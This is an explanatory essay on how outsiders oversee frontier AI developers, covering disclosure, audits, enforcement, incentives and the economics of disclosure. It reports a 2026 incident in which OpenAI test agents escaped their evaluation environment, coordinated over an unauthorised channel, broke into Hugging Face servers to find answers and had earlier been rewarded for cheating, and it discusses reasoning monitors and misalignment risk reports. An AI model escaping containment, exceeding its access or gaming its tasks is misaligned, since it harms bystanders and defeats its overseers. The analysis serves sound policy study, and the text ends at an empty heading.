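# Institutional Oversight of AI Developers' Incentives and Activities

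## What is there to oversee besides an AI developer's models?

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Laws that single out these companies identify them by the computing power they use, their revenue, or both. In institutional oversight, boards, auditors, regulators, courts and other bodies examine what a developer does and why, and can sometimes make it act differently. Most existing rules and voluntary promises ask for the narrower practice of technical disclosure, in which the developer publishes information about its models' capabilities, tests, safeguards, training and known risks.

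### What developers publish

When a developer releases a new model, it publishes a system card reporting the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, for example, OpenAI said it was treating the family's three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Their cybersecurity skills had improved meaningfully but remained below the top level of OpenAI's scale. None reached "High" in AI self-improvement, the category for a model's ability to advance AI research.

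Those ratings come from a safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Some developers also regularly write risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models and practices pose. A risk report therefore covers more of the company's own conduct than a system card does, although the company is still describing itself.

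Scholars advising California's governor were already complaining in 2025 about how much these documents leave out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed data acquisition, safety and security practices, pre-deployment testing and effects after release as topics on which the public knew too little. Security practices are facts about a company that can't be learned by examining its models. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It wanted more disclosure from developers, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

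### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with software tools, and lacked many of the safeguards in the versions customers use. Agents that could not solve their tasks got out of the closed test environment, shared their discoveries through an unauthorised channel, and broke into outside systems to look for the answers. The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

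OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's main public account of the episode, calls it a "warning shot" and says it should never have happened.

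### Activities

A developer's activities include its research, products, investments and partnerships. They also include internal deployment, which is the company's use of its own models, often before releasing them to the public or without ever doing so. Another activity is AI-run research, in which agents write code and run experiments that go into the next model. A rating for AI self-improvement covers what a model can do, but not how much of its research the company hands over to the model or who checks the results.

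The breach grew out of this kind of internal activity. A research model that OpenAI built for its own use, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, drove most of the intrusion. The company had given it a very hard test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised channel.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise the infrastructure around it. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI designed the test itself, with hindsight, so the exact factor calls for some caution, but even a much smaller factor would mean that the danger depended heavily on how OpenAI chose to run the model.

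An outsider could also have known everything about GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which parts of OpenAI had monitors. The company already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations in question. OpenAI concluded that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running.

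### Decisions

Examining a decision means asking who made it, what evidence they had, and who could have objected. OpenAI's staff faced at least three relevant choices before the breach.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the agents' use of that channel. Sabin, citing OpenAI's technical report, reported that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident, closed the gaps it knew of and rebuilt the service. The evaluations resumed, and within days the agents had found new ways around the restrictions.

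According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know that the channel existed or understand what it meant. They therefore had less evidence than the company as a whole. This is a familiar kind of organisational failure, and no amount of testing the model could have revealed it. OpenAI was not quite consistent about how serious the failure was. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have".

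OpenAI has since changed its rules. It promised clearer guidance on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied on 27 June, when the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to end it.

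Less is public about the people higher up. In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. A week later it added that it would take the results of its review to that committee and to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not mention in July or in the August post whether either body had heard about the events of May and June.

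### Incentives

Incentives are what a company and its staff stand to gain or lose by a choice. (OpenAI also found that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, which may have encouraged the behaviour seen in July. Those are the rewards of a model in training, and a separate matter from the interests of the people who train it.)

OpenAI's plainest incentive in this case was speed. In July the company described its new controls as coming "at the cost of research velocity". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the attack had forced a pause in model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. If strict controls slowed research in August, they would presumably have slowed it in May too, so OpenAI had a reason to do without them.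 It also had a reason to want them, since the breach led to the pause, a state investigation and a lawsuit. Finding out which reason weighed more, and with whom, would require seeing what people wrote and said at the time.

Individual employees have their own interests at stake. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three people whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 alleged that the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but colleagues who believe the allegation have a reason to keep quiet, even if it is false.

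### What outsiders learned, and from whom

Before the breach, an attentive outsider could learn from the system card that OpenAI rated its newest models as highly capable in cybersecurity. This made an accident of this general type foreseeable, and a reader could reasonably have asked how the company contained such models during tests. But the card covered Sol, Terra and Luna, while the model that did most of the damage was one that OpenAI never meant to release. Nor could an outsider have learned of the breach from the ratings alone, because they did not change. OpenAI had given the same ratings in the card for an earlier limited preview, and it gave them to Sol and Luna again in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the card for the versions that it released the month after the breach.

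Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. In that short first statement, it credited its security team with discovering the activity but did not mention that other staff had seen warning signs in May and June. It also referred to a "pre-release model", which it described a week later as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Outsiders could only ask for more information. Helen Toner, who heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, called for "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

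OpenAI published the details on 26 August, and it deserves some credit for including much that embarrassed it, such as the missed signals, the evaluations run without monitors and the training that had rewarded cheating. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May.

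On 29 September, The New York Times published a report based partly on company emails. According to Duball's summary in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the company had ignored concerns that staff raised about the models' cybersecurity months before the breach. The emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate or enhanced security checks.

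This evidence is limited because reporters select which emails to quote, and an executive who asks for speed in one message may ask for care in another. The concerns that staff raised months earlier may also not have been about the weaknesses that the agents later used. Still, the emails add a possible motive, which is missing from OpenAI's August post. In that post, the company blamed the missed signs on a failure of escalation, in which one team knew something that the people running the response did not. It didn't mention pressure to test faster.

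Clearer rules and automatic alerts should help a lot if poor escalation is the whole explanation. But if executives had heard the worries and wanted speed anyway, they would have the same reasons to discount the alerts.

### Disclosure, access, audit, supervision and enforcement

These five words refer to separate steps, though people often use them all to mean "transparency". A developer can be subject to one step without being subject to the next.

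Disclosure means that the developer publishes information, choosing what to include unless a law specifies it. Access means that an outsider can examine systems, records or staff that the developer has not opened to the public. In July, Toner had OpenAI's disclosure but no access. OpenAI gave access to METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, so that they could investigate how the models had behaved, and they published their own report.

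An audit requires more than access. The auditor examines the company against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion others can rely on, such as whether the company followed its own rules for stopping a dangerous test. An investigator can establish in detail what some models did without reaching such a conclusion about the company.

Supervision is continuing examination by a public authority that can demand information and corrections. An audit can take place without supervision, because the auditor may report and leave with no official following up. The White House commitments of September 2026 come close to this. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to independent audits and to a board-level committee to review internal reports on the company's controls, as Duball describes. The government announced no mechanism to enforce the promises, which President Trump called "morally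 binding".

Enforcement is the use of legal power to compel or punish, through orders, fines, court judgments or bans on an activity. Supervision can exist with little enforcement. For example, an official might have a standing right to read a developer's incident logs and demand changes, but be unable to penalize a developer that refuses. That official might have learned of the 27 June alert within days and still been unable to stop the test.

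Enforcement can also happen without prior supervision. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. A class action in California alleges that the breach violated the state's law on unauthorised access to computers. These proceedings may uncover emails and internal records that OpenAI would not have chosen to publish. But they start late. The Alabama subpoena went out in the last week of August, about three months after OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet without permission.

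## Why might publishing technical information not be enough?

Publication is the easiest of these steps. Economists have a well-known argument for why companies might publish without a legal requirement, but it rests on several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for frontier AI. According to the argument, if developers gain from looking safe, the careful ones will publish their test results, and outsiders will think the worst of those that don't.

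### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot lie.

Suppose five AI developers have tested how well they contain their models, and scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Customers know the range of scores but not who got which, and they pay more for better containment. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every developer has the average score of 50. The developers with 75 and 100 would therefore rather publish. Customers can then work out that a silent developer scored 0, 25 or 50, so they lower their estimate to 25, and the developer with 50 publishes too. The average of the two remaining scores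 is 12.5, so the developer with 25 also publishes. Only the worst developer is still silent, and everybody knows its score. Economists call this "unravelling". Under these conditions, a law requiring disclosure would tell customers nothing new.

The process stops easily. Suppose that publishing harms a developer as much as losing 30 points would, perhaps because the details help its competitors. The developers with 75 and 100 points still publish. The one with 50 would be left with the equivalent of 20 if it published, but customers assume a silent developer has 25, so it stays silent and customers can't tell it from the two that did worse.

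Outsiders also may not know whether a company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose publication is free again, but there are five more developers, with the same range of containment, that are silent because they never ran the test. A tested developer that scored 0 or 25 now benefits from staying silent too, because outsiders can't tell it from the untested ones, and the seven silent companies average about 39.

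### How well the assumptions fit AI

Both complications are realistic. Developers do worry about helping competitors, and an outsider often can't tell whether a company has run a particular test.

The assumption that sellers can't lie is also too strong. A developer that publishes a containment score is usually reporting on a test that it designed, ran and graded itself. It can mislead without lying by choosing the tasks, the settings and which results go in the summary. Outsiders who can't repeat the test may miss even honest mistakes.

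Customers also may not care about harm to third parties. Hugging Face, for example, was a bystander harmed in the July breach. People who want a good coding assistant have little reason to pay extra to protect somebody else's servers.

Even a developer that wants to look good may face audiences that disagree about what counts as good news. Investors may be pleased to hear that AI is speeding up a company's research, while a safety regulator may be alarmed. A company that has to please both has some reason to be vague, unlike a company in the economists' model, where everybody prefers a higher score.

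Finally, people may not be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. That player earned more if the other player guessed high. Players withheld low numbers more often than the theory predicts, and guessers overestimated the withheld numbers. The players were not AI companies or regulators, and real institutions may learn to be more sceptical, but the theory failed even in a setting much simpler than the AI industry.

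### What developers leave out

If withholding information hurt AI companies, we would expect most of them to disclose a lot. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their most prominent general-purpose models. The criteria covered the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but compiled the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. For these six, they used AI agents to help with the search and checked each finding by hand.

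The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This reading of the scores seems right to me, although scores alone can't establish a motive.

The companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often with too little detail about their methods for anyone to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

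The average was 58 in 2024, and some of the sharp drop since then probably comes from changes in how it was measured. The researchers changed many of their criteria and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company also submitted its own report in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Firmer evidence of a decline comes from individual companies that stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the three best scorers in 2025, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but then stopped.

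Companies also earn points on the index for describing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. IBM's score of 95 is therefore evidence that the company is open, but it is little evidence of how safe its models are.

### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

A developer can publish a true statement but omit information that would change how people understand it. Something like this happened in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is 186 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

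One of its subjects was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold. The company must observe or expect its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speed-up, rather than, say, a larger supply of computing power. Whether the speed-up was above or below a factor of two therefore mattered a great deal.

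*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of an Anthropic report with the private version the company gave METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

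METR based its own view on both versions of the section on automated research and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence gave Anthropic's best guess, "not yet," so it was not false. The company also deserves credit for showing METR the private version, which it could have withheld. But readers in August learned that Anthropic was below two without learning that Anthropic itself was unsure. They learned of its uncertainty nearly 12 weeks later, from METR's review on 5 November.

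Readers could not have settled the matter from published test scores either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests had become too easy to register further gains. Outsiders had little besides the company's judgement to rely on for this question.

### Reading the documents

Even METR's specialists relied on unpublished material, as they also did for Anthropic's previous risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. A legislator or journalist with only the public version would have struggled to reach that conclusion with any confidence.

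In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford discuss more generally the limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. They point out that an organisation can bury an important fact under a mass of material, that looking inside a system is not the same as understanding it, and that a system may change after somebody has described it. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software, not only the code. Their argument is conceptual and predates today's frontier models, but it fits the Hugging Face incident well because part of that failure lay between OpenAI's teams rather than inside its model.

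Readers may struggle to correct for a developer's interests by trusting its claims a little less, because research on conflicts of interest suggests that people are bad at this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could study the jars up close sent them suggestions. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the volunteers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 if they did.

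Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse, perhaps because advisers expected people to discount it, or felt free to exaggerate once people had been warned. The volunteers did discount the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who weren't told about the conflict.

These advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. This is only partly encouraging in the case of AI developers. A company can refuse to pay its evaluators, for instance, but it can't stop having a commercial interest in its own models.

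Evaluators now disclose some of their own ties to developers. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) notes that it worked unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. Readers can tell from this that they should be careful, but they can't tell how careful to be. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, are more helpful because they also report how Anthropic used its power over their review. They say that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but that it redacted nothing and their conclusions stayed the same.

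### Secrets and delays

Some facts should stay out of public documents. A full account of a biological weapons test might help someone build a weapon, and a detailed map of a company's security would be useful to thieves. Companies also have trade secrets. One entry on the contents page of Anthropic's February risk report reads only "Appendix redacted", so the public doesn't know the appendix's subject. METR had much deeper access for a separate investigation, but in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

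Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is serious, but the redactions also protect the company from competitors and critics, and the public can't tell how much each motive contributed. Demanding more publication won't help where the details really are dangerous, so someone outside the company has to read them in confidence.

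Published information may also come too late. System cards come out when a model is released, but by then the company may have used the model for months, and some models may never be released. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had a model called "Model 2" that was apparently more powerful than its best public model, and that it did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web notes that Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release.

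Hidden models can also distort the picture of the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that there had been a single jump in capability and otherwise no change of pace. With the internal models added, that reading no longer works. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

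Anthropic's risk reports help because they are published on a schedule and cover unreleased models. But they come out only every three to six months, and in July OpenAI's agents got around new restrictions within days.

### When the news is bad

Even if a developer publishes everything that matters on time and people understand it, nobody has to act on it. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low" in high-stakes settings. Axios reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. That may have been sensible, since the estimated risk was still low, but Anthropic both measured the risk and decided how much of it other people should bear.

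Safety frameworks are supposed to set thresholds at which bad news leads to action, but the developer controls these too. Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI-accelerated research and judges when it has met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It can also change its thresholds, and The Next Web reports that it had rewritten two of them by the time of the August report.

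Ananny and Crawford warn that transparency does little when the people who see a problem have no power over those who caused it. Most readers of a risk report can respond by writing a critical article or cancelling a subscription. A regulator reading the same 186-page report could order the company to stop, if it had that authority.

### What disclosure has achieved elsewhere

Still, disclosure has sometimes changed what companies do. The standard example is the US Toxics Release Inventory. In 1986, two years after a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people, Congress required factories to report how much of certain chemicals they released each year. The government published each factory's figures but did not order anyone to release less. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list nevertheless fell by nearly half over about a decade.

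Investors seem to have paid attention to the inventory. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in it lost stock market value when the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) showed that the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

This is good evidence, but the factories reported their own figures. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared those figures with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported falls did not always match what the monitors measured. Their statistical tests raised particular doubts about the figures for lead and nitric acid. They could find this out only because the government was also measuring the air.

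Restaurant hygiene grades are the other favourite example. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their inspection results as a letter grade. Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent.

The health result has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. It fell similarly in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

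Even if restaurant hygiene grades do work, they rely on an inspector who visits the kitchen, applies the same criteria to every restaurant and summarizes the findings in a letter that customers can understand. AI developers publish long documents about themselves in their own formats, so a similar grade for them would first require an outside inspector.

### Disclosure as a base for other checks

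Few advocates of disclosure think it is enough. Their better argument is that other forms of oversight would be harder without it. METR was able to say that Anthropic's public wording was less informative than its private wording because Anthropic had published something to compare. An employee who knows that a company skipped a test has a much clearer complaint if the company promised in writing to run it. Auditors also need criteria, and published safety frameworks supply some.

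Publication can also start a useful argument. After criticizing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed, but nobody could compel it to do so. This kind of correction also depends on the company publishing something in the first place.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy supports more than publication alone. For Bommasani and colleagues, transparency "begins with" requiring companies to publish information about their systems, and their other measures build on this. The "verify" half of "trust but verify" comes from whistleblowers, and from outside researchers with legal protection for testing models in good faith, who can reveal facts that developers do not publish.

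Disclosure can also go beyond technical facts to cover how a company makes decisions. The original criteria of the Foundation Model Transparency Index included how a company decides to release a model. A law could require more disclosure of this kind, such as who approved a risky test and what they knew. The company would still write the answer, but it would commit itself to an account that an employee, an auditor or a court could later contradict.

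### Sharing the models themselves

Another argument for openness concerns the race between developers and doesn't depend on readers. Companies automate AI research partly because a strong internal model helps them build the next one faster than their rivals can. Under a proposal for "internal model transparency", a developer that started using a new model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies.

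One company might have the best coding model while another has the best data for training a scientific model. At present, the first company can use its coding model to catch up in science. If both had the coding model, the second could combine it with its own data and stay ahead. Companies would then gain less of an advantage from building a better research tool, so they would have less reason to rush. Rivals could also test each other's internal models for dangerous behaviour. Somebody outside OpenAI might have noticed before July what its research prototype was inclined to do.

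*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, goes further and would have developers publish every improvement in their methods.

The proposal accounts for developers' incentives, which most disclosure rules don't. But it could easily make things worse at first, because companies that had fallen behind would get better tools and rejoin the race. Anthropic gives this effect as its reason for redacting METR's findings. Companies would also keep building strong coding models because customers pay for them. And a developer could offer its rivals a weakened version of its model, or charge so much that nobody used it. To prevent that, an official would need access to the company to check which model its own staff were using.

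## Which incentives shape developers' decisions, and how can outsiders examine them?

The proposal to share internal models depends on a guess about why companies hurry. Outsiders gained a way to check part of that guess in autumn 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Before the sale, US law required the company to publish a prospectus for investors that described its finances, contracts and risks.

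### Revenue and computing costs

Anthropic earned 83 per cent of its 2025 revenue by charging customers for how much they used its models, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus. Customers who pay this way can cut their spending quickly. Nolan's *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses* (2026), which covers an earlier draft leaked in September, reports that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of the year's revenue. Many of the largest customers had no long-term contract.

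A company in this position has to release new models often to keep them about as good as its rivals'. Customers seem to respond quickly to differences in quality. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent to $17.0 billion, after more than doubling in the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. (The S-1 is the form that contains the prospectus.) Summer may also be a weak season for AI use, which could explain some of the slowdown.

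Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Releasing a model late would delay revenue but not most of these payments.

Still, Anthropic could easily afford to hold back a model for a few weeks. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in cash on hand, and on 18 November the company priced its new shares at $83 each, enough to raise another $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The pressure comes more from what investors expect, since they are paying for years of further growth.

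### Rivals

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

A month later, Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). So one company can pause on its own despite fearing its rivals, though that fear probably limits how long the pause can last.

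This fear is harder to document than revenue. Executives have reason to exaggerate it, because they can use a dangerous rival to justify almost any decision. A record of whether and how a company changed its test schedule after learning of a competitor's launch date would be better evidence than their statements.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and they also supply much of its cloud computing. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Huxiu puts its agreements with Amazon and Microsoft at about $110 billion and $45 billion. A cloud supplier gains when a developer trains larger models and serves more users, even if the developer profits little from doing so.

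These companies may not have much formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". If so, their influence would have to come through contracts or from Anthropic's need for their computers. For example, a supplier could make extra capacity depend on a sales target without voting on any safety question.

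### Staff shares and pay

Employees of AI companies often own shares or rights to them. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Holdings this large give employees a reason to want good news before the next sale, which can encourage haste, but also a reason to prevent a disaster that would make their remaining shares worthless.

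Which effect is stronger depends on the details of pay and promotion. Someone who can sell their shares next month has less to fear from an accident in three years than someone who must wait five years to sell. It also matters whether a manager's bonus depends on a launch date, and whether the head of a product team has a say in promoting the people who test the product. Developers publish very little about these arrangements.

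### Reasons to be careful

Caution can be good for business, because companies that give a developer their confidential data want to believe it is careful. In April 2026, Anthropic declared its Claude Mythos model too risky for public release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought this stance could benefit the company in the long run.

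But developers mainly improve their reputations through care that people can see. The press covers a decision to withhold a powerful model, but not the routine monitoring of an internal test. OpenAI's unmonitored tests did no visible harm to its reputation until its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Business customers also want more than safety. In September, OpenAI said it would limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Around the same time, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to address complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer needless refusals are an improvement, but the same complaints could also persuade a developer to weaken a safeguard it needs.

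The US government, a still more demanding customer, wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The refusal may have impressed some buyers, but it is still fairly good evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue to keep a restriction.

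Liability gives developers another reason to be careful. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a copyright case over pirated books. The authors could point to particular books, and copyright law sets damages for each work. The victim of a cyberattack would usually find it much harder to win a case against a developer, because they would need to show that an AI model made a difference to the attack and that its developer had been careless.

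There may not be enough money to pay the victims of the worst accidents. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so other people would bear the remaining losses.

### A simple model of an early release

Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have compared what an offender gains with the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With the harm added, the same idea gives a rule for an AI company. It releases a model early if

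G > pF + sH

where G is its gain from releasing early, p is the chance that a regulator detects the broken rule, F is the fine, H is the expected harm, and s is the share of that harm that the company itself bears.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company can release a model now or spend two more months on tests that the law requires. Releasing now earns it an extra $300 million. A regulator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the skipped tests and would fine the company $500 million, so the expected penalty is $50 million. Skipping the tests also adds a 10 per cent chance of an accident that costs $10 billion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The company would bear a tenth of this, or $100 million.

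Its expected cost is therefore $150 million, and it releases the model. Even if customers gain $200 million from having the model sooner, the total benefit of the release is only half the expected harm. The table gives the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Expected penalty | Company's share of harm | Total cost to company | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $100m | $150m | Release early |
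| Chance of detection rises to 50% | $250m | $100m | $350m | Wait |
| Fine rises to $2.5bn | $250m | $100m | $350m | Wait |
| Company bears 30% of the harm | $50m | $300m | $350m | Wait |

Better detection and a larger fine have the same effect here, but the fine is easier to arrange. A legislature can raise it by changing one line of a law, while better detection requires someone who can find out that the company skipped the tests.

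Liability works better for harms a company could survive than for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose the accident is ten times rarer and ten times worse, with a 1 per cent chance of costing $100 billion. The expected harm is still $1 billion. If the company is liable for all of it but owns only $20 billion, its expected loss from liability is 1 per cent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Adding the original $50 million penalty brings the total to $250 million, so the company still releases early. Making it liable for more would not change that decision, because it already could not pay the full amount.

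A rival changes the result again. If a competitor is about to launch and the early release is worth $600 million rather than $300 million, none of the three changes in the table is enough. A rule that made the competitor run the same tests would bring the gain back down. (Competitors can't simply agree to wait, because antitrust law may forbid it.)

Penalties can also be too high. If the expected harm were only $100 million, the public would be better off with the early release, which is worth $500 million to the company and its customers. A fine of $2.5 billion with a 50 per cent chance of detection would still deter the release. Opponents of strict rules reasonably worry about this, since regulators often won't know H any better than the company does.

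The model treats a company as one person who knows all the numbers. In July, OpenAI's leaders didn't know about the unauthorised channel their agents were using, so a larger fine would have helped only if it had made somebody look for the problem sooner.

### What companies choose to study

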